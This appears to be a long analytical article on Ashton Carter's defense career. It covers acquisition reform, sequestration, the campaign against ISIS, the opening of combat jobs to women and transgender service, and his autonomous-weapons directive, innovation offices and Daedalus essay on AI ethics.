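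Carter also shares the credit. Congress had passed its own reform law in May 2009, and Gates had canceled several troubled programs. Frank Kendall, Carter's deputy, designed Better Buying Power with him (Pellerin 2015, *Annual Report Shows Progress in Acquisition*) and then ran it for more than five years. It probably saved money. GAO put the savings from should-cost and related reforms at $21 billion by 2016, though that figure depends on the accuracy of the forecasts it was measured against. There is little sign that the initiative permanently changed how weapons programs perform.

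### Sequestration

As deputy secretary, Carter signed the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and had to manage budget cuts that almost nobody wanted. In August 2011 Congress had passed a law that would impose automatic cuts, called sequestration, if it failed to agree on $1.2 trillion of savings. It failed, and the cuts were due to take effect on January 2, 2013.

On September 25, 2012, Carter ordered commanders and managers to carry on "without taking any steps that assume sequestration will occur", in a memo that The Washington Times (2012) obtained. He was following the White House budget office, which had told all agencies that summer to keep spending as normal. The services did not begin planning for the cuts until December. Congress then postponed the cuts to March 1, 2013, and on January 10 Carter told the department to start saving money through reversible steps, such as freezing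 hiring and reducing travel. Government Executive's *Pentagon No. 2 issues guidance to 'mitigate' budget uncertainty* (2013) noted that this followed "months of near-silence".

The cuts came to $37.2 billion, or about 7% of the money they applied to. Military pay was exempt. GAO's *Sequestration* (2013) gives the breakdown:

| Account | Cut (billions) | Share of account |
|---|---|---|
| Operations and maintenance | $20.3 | 7.2% |
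| Procurement | $9.8 | 6.7% |
| Research, development and testing | $6.1 | 8.1% |
| Construction and other | $1.0 | about 4% |

Training suffered most visibly. The Army cut it back for all units except those deployed, about to deploy or stationed overseas. The Air Force grounded about a third of its active-duty combat units from April until July. The Navy canceled or delayed voyages, reducing its deployed forces by 10%, according to GAO's *DOD Sequestration*. Delays will also add an estimated $56.7 million to the cost of buying the Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft over the life of the program.

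The department first told its civilian staff to expect up to 22 days of unpaid leave, then lowered the figure to 11. In the end, about 640,000 employees took six days, which saved roughly $1 billion. GAO found that employees filed more than 32,000 appeals, most of which were still unresolved a year later.

Carter defended his timing by pointing out that the measures themselves were harmful. In remarks published by Joint Base Langley-Eustis, he said the department normally hired about 1,000 people a week and would have been foolish to stop before it had to. That is a good reason to delay cuts but a poor reason to delay planning, which does little harm. The fiscal year had begun in October, so by March the services had only seven months to find a full year's savings. If spending is even through the year, a 7.2% cut to the operating budget becomes a cut of about 12% over those months. Much of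 the blame belongs to Congress for the cuts and to the White House for the silence, but Carter signed the order not to plan. He did better once the cuts began. The department used about $5 billion of unspent money from earlier years to protect weapons programs, and avoided canceling any major ones.

### The plan to retake Mosul and Raqqa

The Islamic State (ISIS) captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, in June 2014, and had its Syrian capital at Raqqa. American air strikes began that August. When Carter became secretary in February 2015, the war was going badly. ISIS took the Iraqi city of Ramadi in May, and by September a $500 million program to train Syrian rebels had only four or five fighting.

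In October 2015, Carter and General Joseph Dunford, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, began work on a campaign plan against ISIS, Carter later told PBS. They briefed Obama in December, and Carter described the plan publicly to troops in January 2016. Local forces would take Mosul and Raqqa with support from American air power, artillery, advisers and commandos. Carter did not ask for a large American ground force, though it would probably have won faster. He argued that ISIS would return unless local people held the ground afterwards, and that an American army would provoke the kind of resistance it had met in Iraq after 2003.

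The plan worked inward from smaller places that controlled the roads:

| When retaken | Place | Main ground force |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Ramadi, Iraq | Iraqi army and counterterrorism troops |
| June 2016 | Fallujah, Iraq | Iraqi forces and Shia militias |
| July 2016 | Qayyarah West airfield, Iraq | Iraqi army |
| August 2016 | Manbij, Syria | Syrian Democratic Forces |
| July 2017 | Mosul | Iraqi forces, with Kurdish help outside the city |
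| October 2017 | Raqqa | Syrian Democratic Forces |

Carter (2017) wrote in *Behind the Plan to Defeat ISIS* that the airfield was essential because it lay 40 miles south of Mosul and became the supply base for the attack. He left office in January 2017 with the eastern half of Mosul nearly taken and Raqqa still in ISIS hands. The Trump administration continued the same approach, as Carter acknowledged, and ISIS lost its last village in March 2019.

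In his memoir, *Inside the Five-Sided Box* (2019), and elsewhere, Carter contends that his predecessors left him a campaign without a coherent plan. Some planning had taken place, though. In February 2015, days after he took office, an officer at Central Command told reporters that 20,000 to 25,000 Iraqi troops would attack Mosul that spring, a hopeless timetable. The memoir is the main source for Carter's private talks with Obama and Dunford, and he had an obvious interest in how those talks came across. The order in which the cities fell is on the public record and fits his account well.

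Local forces suffered most of the losses. Iraq's elite Counter Terrorism Service had 40% losses in Mosul, according to a Pentagon budget document. In Syria, the US's strongest partner was a Kurdish militia that Turkey, a NATO ally, regarded as part of a terrorist group. Turkey sent its army into northern Syria in August 2016, partly to block the militia, and attacked the militia directly in 2018 and 2019. Carter had no other Syrian force that could take Raqqa, but his plan did not settle what would happen to the militia afterwards.

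The air strikes also killed civilians, far more than the Pentagon said at the time. The American-led coalition has acknowledged killing about 1,400 civilians in Iraq and Syria since 2014, while the monitoring group Airwars estimates at least 8,000. For a 2017 article in *The New York Times Magazine*, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of 103 air strikes in northern Iraq, including some in the town of Qayyarah. They found that one strike in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the coalition reported. Their sample covered only three areas, but they inspected the sites in person, which the military rarely did. In July 2016, during the fight for Manbij, American aircraft hit the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar. The coalition admitted to as many as 24 civilian deaths, but Khan later found that more than 120 villagers had died.

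The worst bombing came after Carter left. Amnesty International and Airwars counted more than 1,600 civilians killed by the coalition in Raqqa in 2017, and a single American strike in Mosul that March killed at least 105. Carter still bears some responsibility. A plan that sends lightly armed local troops into a crowded city relies on bombs and shells, and in December 2016, while he was still secretary, the coalition let officers closer to the fighting around Mosul approve strikes. Leaving ISIS in control would also have cost many lives, and ISIS killed thousands of Mosul's residents during the battle. The later evidence contradicts the Pentagon's claims about how precisely it retook the cities, though the case for retaking them still holds.

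### Opening combat jobs to women

In January 2013 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta lifted the ban on women in ground combat and gave the services three years to open every job or ask for an exception. By late 2015 about 220,000 positions, a tenth of the military, were still closed. The Army, Navy, Air Force and special operations command asked for no exceptions. The Marine Corps wanted to keep women out of infantry and some other front-line jobs, and based its case on an experiment.

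The Marines had formed a battalion-sized task force of about 400 volunteers, roughly a quarter of them women. In spring 2015 its squads and crews repeated combat tasks in California, such as marching with heavy loads, firing at targets and carrying casualties. Some groups were all male and others included one or more women. Researchers timed them, scored their shooting and recorded injuries. All-male groups did better on 93 of the 134 tasks, and mixed groups on two. All-male squads were faster in every tactical movement, and the gap was wider when the group carried heavy weapons. Among the infantry volunteers, 40.5% of the women suffered muscle or bone injuries, compared with 18.8% of the men.

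Critics, including Navy Secretary Ray Mabus, who oversaw the Marine Corps, objected to the experiment's design. Many of the men had served in combat units, while most of the women came from other jobs or straight from infantry training, so the test partly measured experience. The women also did not have to pass a demanding standard for each job before they joined. The experiment therefore compared average volunteers, and the Marines' physical tests showed that the fittest women overlapped with the less fit men. A slower squad is still a danger in combat, and the injury figures in particular needed to be addressed. But the results are more relevant to how to select Marines than to whether to exclude all women.

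On December 3, 2015, Carter opened every military job to women, without exception. He said he had read the Marines' findings and that the services should assign people by ability, using the same standards for both sexes. He expected this to mean few women in some jobs. He refused to exempt the Marines because the services fight together and he wanted one policy for all of them. Dunford, who had recommended the exception when he commanded the Marines, did not attend the announcement.

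Ten years later about 3,800 women were serving in the Army's infantry, armor and artillery, and about 700 in similar Marine jobs. More than 150 had completed the Army's Ranger course. The Army used the same job-specific strength tests for both sexes, but until 2025 the general fitness test it had adopted in 2022 let women in combat jobs pass with lower scores. In September 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that combat jobs use the highest male standard, and said that if no women qualified, so be it. The jobs remained open to women, but in early 2026 the Pentagon commissioned a six-month review of how women had affected the performance of ground combat units.

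### Transgender troops

Until 2016 the services could discharge people for being transgender. Carter set up a working group on the policy in July 2015, and the Pentagon hired RAND, a research organization, to estimate the effects of changing it. RAND had no count of transgender troops, so its researchers applied rates from civilian surveys and private insurance claims to the military's 1.3 million active-duty members. They estimated that 1,320 to 6,630 were transgender, that 29 to 129 a year would seek treatment that might affect their ability to deploy, and that care would add $2.4 million to $8.4 million a year to health costs, an increase of at most 0.13%. They also found no significant harm to how units worked together in foreign militaries that allowed transgender people to serve.

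On June 30, 2016, Carter immediately ended the ban for serving transgender troops and gave the services a year to prepare for transgender recruits, who would need to have been stable in their gender for 18 months. He argued that the military needed the best people available and had already spent heavily on training those already serving. In 2018 Defense Secretary James Mattis's staff objected that RAND had relied on thin data and understated the effect on readiness. They were right about the data, but RAND's cost estimate was close. The Pentagon said in 2025 that it had spent $52 million on transition-related care between 2015 and 2024, or $5 million to $6 million a year.

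Carter had allowed transgender troops to serve openly, but President Trump announced a ban in 2017, and a restrictive version took effect in 2019. President Biden reversed it in 2021, and Trump ordered a new ban in January 2025. The Supreme Court let that ban take effect in May while lawsuits continued, and the Pentagon began to remove transgender troops. Carter had made both personnel decisions on his authority as secretary, without an act of Congress, so a later administration could undo either one the same way.

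## Technology policy, military AI and the Belfer Center, 2012–2022

### Directive 3000.09

On November 21, 2012, Carter signed Directive 3000.09, a policy on weapons that select their own targets. No country had announced such a policy before, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). Paul Scharre, then a civilian official at the Pentagon, led the group that drafted it.

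The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Its main rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and the right level varies. A ship's crew under missile attack may only have time to switch on the defensive guns, while a drone crew watching a house can study each person who enters.

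The directive sorted weapons by how the military meant to use them:

| Intended use | Senior review under the 2012 text |
|---|---|
| Striking only targets that a person has selected, as most homing missiles do ("semi-autonomous") | No |
| Defending a crewed ship, vehicle or base against sudden or mass attack, under human supervision and without selecting people as targets | No |
| Nonlethal attack on equipment, such as jamming | No |
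| Any other autonomous use, such as hunting tanks or soldiers | Yes |

The directive did not cover cyber weapons, mines or unguided munitions. If a weapon needed review, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve it before formal development and again before fielding. They had to make sure the weapon would finish an attack within the time its commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. Before fielding, they also needed realistic tests and a legal review. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary, then Carter, could waive everything except the legal review.

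Ten years later Carter (2022), in *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, described a stricter policy than the directive sets out. People had often asked him as secretary whether there would be autonomous lethal weapons. He answered that the Pentagon would not use "truly autonomous systems" for lethal force, and he cited the directive as the official policy. But the directive allows a lethal autonomous weapon to go into service if it passes both reviews. The physicist Mark Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, recognized this within a week of the directive's release and called the document a "stony rejection" of the ban he wanted.

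Carter may have used "truly autonomous" to mean a weapon over which nobody exercises any judgment. That would rule out very little, because someone always decides to switch the weapon on. Or he may have been describing how he intended to use his discretion, in which case the promise lapsed when he left office. Either way, readers of the essay could easily conclude that the United States had renounced autonomous weapons.

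### The 2023 revision and the 2026 order

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reissued the directive in January 2023, three months after Carter's death. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and told reporters that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) kept the human-judgment rule and the two reviews. It added a working group to support the reviewers, a set of ethical principles for AI, and a new exemption for supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels.

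A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. The 2012 text didn't define the phrase, so an operator could have "selected" every tank of a certain model in a province and left the weapon to find them. The 2023 text closed this gap with a small addition, under which a particular formation of tanks counts as a group but a model of tank doesn't. Human Rights Watch objected in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) that the Pentagon had missed the chance to clear up other ambiguities, including the one in "appropriate levels".

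On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). One aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Hegseth in a letter how he would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would put a framework based on human judgment into law but also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The 90 days ended in early September, and the latest public version still appears to be from 2023.

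The debate has also moved from drones to software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that programs now combine sensor data, pick targets and assign weapons to them, but people still look for autonomy in the drone that is used at the end of this process. CSIS wants the directive to cover any software that can select and engage targets by itself. Carter's text exempts a wide range of targeting software from senior review, because a program that finds and ranks targets counts as semi-autonomous as long as a person makes the final selection.

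### Three offices for outside technologists

In the *Daedalus* essay, Carter recalled that when he first worked at the Pentagon, most new technology came from the United States and much of it was government-funded. By the time he became secretary, the best of it was commercial and global. He set up three offices to reach it.

The Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx) opened in Silicon Valley in 2015 to attract companies that avoided Pentagon contracts because they took too long. At first it could make introductions but had little money and no quick way to sign a contract. In May 2016 Carter replaced its leaders, put the entrepreneur and former fighter pilot Raj Shah in charge, and had the unit report directly to him. It then hired companies within two or three months to build prototypes, using a flexible type of contract that Congress had recently expanded. If a prototype worked, the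 military could buy it in quantity without another competition. One early project produced software to replace the whiteboard that planners in Qatar used to match tanker aircraft to the jets fighting ISIS. The Air Force estimated that the software saved hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of fuel a week.

The Pentagon dropped "Experimental" from the unit's name in 2018, and Congress gave it nearly $1 billion for 2024. By the unit's own count, about half of its completed prototypes had led to production contracts. That is a good rate for experimental work, but it doesn't measure how much the products mattered to the troops. GAO reported in February 2025 that the unit had not set the goals and measures needed to judge whether it was meeting the military's most important needs. The unit also helped lead Replicator, which aimed to field thousands of cheap drones by August 2025 but had delivered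 only hundreds by then. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the unit's director, Owen West, has taken leave to set up the new command.

The Defense Digital Service, created in 2015, hired engineers from technology companies for short tours because the Pentagon lacked people who could write and repair modern software. In spring 2016 it ran "Hack the Pentagon", in which more than 1,400 approved hackers looked for flaws in public Pentagon websites. They found 138 valid flaws, at a cost of about $150,000. The service depended heavily on support from senior officials, and in spring 2025 nearly all its remaining staff resigned, blaming pressure from Elon Musk's cost-cutting team.

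Carter created the Defense Innovation Board in 2016 so that people who had run technology companies and laboratories could advise the secretary. Eric Schmidt chaired it while he was still executive chairman of Google's parent company, which was awkward because Google wanted Pentagon business. In 2019 the board proposed that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Pentagon adopted these five principles in February 2020 and wrote them into the 2023 directive, which revised Carter's best-known policy.

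### The Belfer Center

In July 2017 Carter succeeded Graham Allison, who had run the Belfer Center for 22 years. Carter's co-director was Eric Rosenbach, his former chief of staff at the Pentagon. Rosenbach started a project on protecting elections from hackers, which produced handbooks for campaigns and election officials.

In 2018 Carter launched the Technology and Public Purpose project, which put into practice the argument of his 2017 essay on the atomic scientists. The project supported fellows, brought together scientists and engineers from Boston's universities, and published fact sheets for lawmakers on subjects such as deepfakes. Its 2019 study of Congress examined how legislators could regain the technical advice they lost when they closed OTA, where Carter had begun his policy career. Congress has not reopened the agency. The project trained people and produced clear material,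 but it is hard to identify a law or regulation that it changed.

In September 2021 President Biden appointed Carter to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of about 30 outside experts. He held that seat and the Belfer directorship until he died on October 24, 2022, aged 68.

### The *Daedalus* essay

Carter's essay on AI came out in spring 2022. He writes that while working on the directive, he imagined facing the cameras the morning after an air strike had killed bystanders and telling reporters, "It's tragic, but it's not our fault: the machine did it." He calls this answer immoral. People chose the program, the data and how to use it, and the rest of the essay covers how they can make those choices well enough to defend themselves when something goes wrong.

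Carter rejects the usual safeguard, a "man in the loop", as "technically ignorant and utterly infeasible". Such machines are meant to work faster than people and often out of contact with them, so nobody can sit inside the circuit "like a living chip". His example is an anti-aircraft missile that steers itself to its target with a camera or radar in its nose.

This is the weakest part of the essay. People who want a human in the loop generally mean that someone should approve each target, and a person usually does pick the aircraft before firing the missile. Carter's own directive classes such missiles as semi-autonomous for this reason. He has a better case when jamming cuts the link to a drone, or when dozens of missiles arrive at once.

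In place of the loop, Carter proposes checks on the three parts of any AI system.

An AI program makes so many small calculations that nobody can usually trace how it reached a result. Carter therefore wanted buyers to write ethical requirements into contracts. In his experience, engineers who said "it can't be done" usually found a way once the sale depended on it. He also wanted checks on the design process, modeled on the rule for nuclear weapons that no one may handle a bomb without a second person qualified in the same specialty. Even as secretary of defense, he could not be alone with one. While running the Nunn–Lugar program, he had seen such rules help keep weapons safe as the Soviet state fell apart. For AI, several qualified people would review each important change, and a second AI would run the program on huge numbers of inputs to look for odd results. Because companies guard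 their code, the government would help certify that they had met common standards.

In Carter's view, auditors should ask where an AI system's data came from, who labeled it, whether it is biased or out of date, and whether it covers minorities and other rare cases. They should examine both the training data and the data the system will process in use, and check how well the two match. Bad data may still produce useful hints, but nobody should base a sensitive decision on it.

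How much an application is checked should depend on the harm an error could do. Showing someone an advertisement for the wrong product does little harm. Carter puts the use of force, policing, health care and self-driving vehicles among the applications that need the most scrutiny.

Two checkers help only if they make different mistakes. If each independently misses one fault in ten, a fault gets past both one time in a hundred. If they tend to miss the same faults, the rate can be nearly one in ten. A testing AI that learned from the same data as the program it tests can have this problem too. Carter asks for checkers with "equal training and qualifications", which ensures that both are competent but not that they make different mistakes.

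### An illustration: finding rocket launchers

Suppose an army wants software that scans drone video and marks vehicles that look like rocket launchers. The case and its numbers are invented.

The contract requires the algorithm to label unfamiliar objects "unknown" instead of forcing them into a category. Two engineers from separate teams approve each change. Tests in which an AI alters thousands of images show that the algorithm mistakes trucks carrying irrigation pipes for launchers.

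The data audit finds the cause. The training pictures show a desert in summer, but the army will operate over farmland in winter, and hardly any of the pictures include farm trucks. The team collects local images and retrains the program.

The last check is whether the program is accurate enough for its intended use. After retraining, it finds 95% of launchers and wrongly marks 1% of other vehicles. If an area has 10,000 vehicles and only 20 are launchers, it will mark 19 launchers and about 100 harmless vehicles, so only 16% of its marks will be right. That is good enough to tell an analyst where to look, but nowhere near good enough to justify firing. An analyst who spends three minutes on each of the 119 marks needs about six hours. Under the directive, the system would need no senior review while the analyst selects the targets, but would need it if the army let the program fire by itself.

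### China and the cost of restraint

Carter expected the United States and China to develop separate technology systems because Xi Jinping had chosen that course. He thought the contest would be harder to manage than the Cold War, since the United States and the Soviet Union had not traded in advanced technology. He recommended careful limits on sensitive exports, alliances that would bring most of the world into the American system, and above all more research funding and better conditions for innovation at home. He doubted that China's larger population gave it an important data advantage, and knew of no AI that had become qualitatively better because it had three times as much data. In his last months, the US government acted on both investment and exports. It approved large subsidies for chip factories in August 2022 and restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China that October.

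He also expected that China would not accept the same moral limits, but argued that this would not disadvantage the United States, because good engineering can deliver both performance and ethics. He offered no measurements to support this. The launcher example partly supports him. Firing at every mark would waste about 100 missiles on harmless vehicles, so careful checking saves ammunition as well as lives. But if the launchers move every hour, most would escape during six hours of checking, and giving the analyst only 30 seconds per mark would make the approval close to a formality.

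In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that AI targeting was already shortening the time people have to intervene, so human approval might not amount to control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS describes Russia as free of Western ethical limits and learning from each use of its autonomous drones in Ukraine. Carter's directive exempted ship defenses from senior review and allowed waivers for urgent needs, which would have been unnecessary if caution had no drawbacks. His claim holds for faults that testing can find in advance, but not when the safeguard is time for a person to think.

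### Who answers for a mistake

Carter also wrote that AI had produced no "qualitatively new ethical quandaries". He argued that old principles still apply to the new abilities technology creates, as the rules of just war applied to nuclear weapons. He allowed that a new ethical puzzle might appear one day.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime for a soldier, it may be unfair to blame the programmer, who could not foresee it, or the commander, who could not control it, and it is pointless to punish the machine. Carter doesn't discuss this argument, but it applies to his own position. He thinks it unreasonable to blame the seller or user of a system unless someone was negligent, and he considers occasional tragedies defensible if people did the checks with care. On that view, a defense secretary could have to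 tell a press conference that bystanders were dead, that he had checked everything and that nobody was to blame. That would be a better answer than "the machine did it", but the families might not see much difference.

Accidents with older technology can also happen without negligence, but an autonomous weapon makes a choice that used to belong to a person who could answer for it. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorizing fire that wounded two of his own men. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. Ramos thinks AI might have prevented the error by spotting contradictions in the reports, but he would not let it decide whom to shoot in close ground combat, where soldiers have to judge what people intend.

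Carter left artificial general intelligence out of the essay because, he said, the term had no precise meaning and nobody could say when it would arrive. He joked that human immortality might come first. His checks depend on knowing a system's use and data in advance, so they would be much harder to apply to a system that takes a general goal and works out for itself how to achieve it.

### A treaty or a review

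The case for a binding treaty has grown stronger since Carter wrote. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, reports that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, Ukraine, in about 2024, and that such weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. He argues that the laws of war govern human decisions and don't fit machines that choose their own targets. A Pentagon directive binds only the Pentagon, and a president can order it rewritten in 90 days. A treaty would be harder to abandon and would also cover other armies.

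The first argument for Carter's approach is that a treaty ban would be hard to enforce. The same drone can wait for a person's approval or attack without it, depending on its software, and an inspector can't see the difference from outside. A state that ignored the treaty would gain an advantage over those that obeyed it. Governments also disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds the same problem in the American debate. A broad ban could prohibit ship defenses that save lives, while a review can examine each weapon and its tests.

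These arguments are strongest against a ban on all autonomous weapons. A narrower treaty could ban those that select people as targets, as the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021, and leave the rest to national reviews like Carter's. Cheating would still be hard to detect, but the treaty would give compliant armies a clear rule to follow and a reason to condemn violators.
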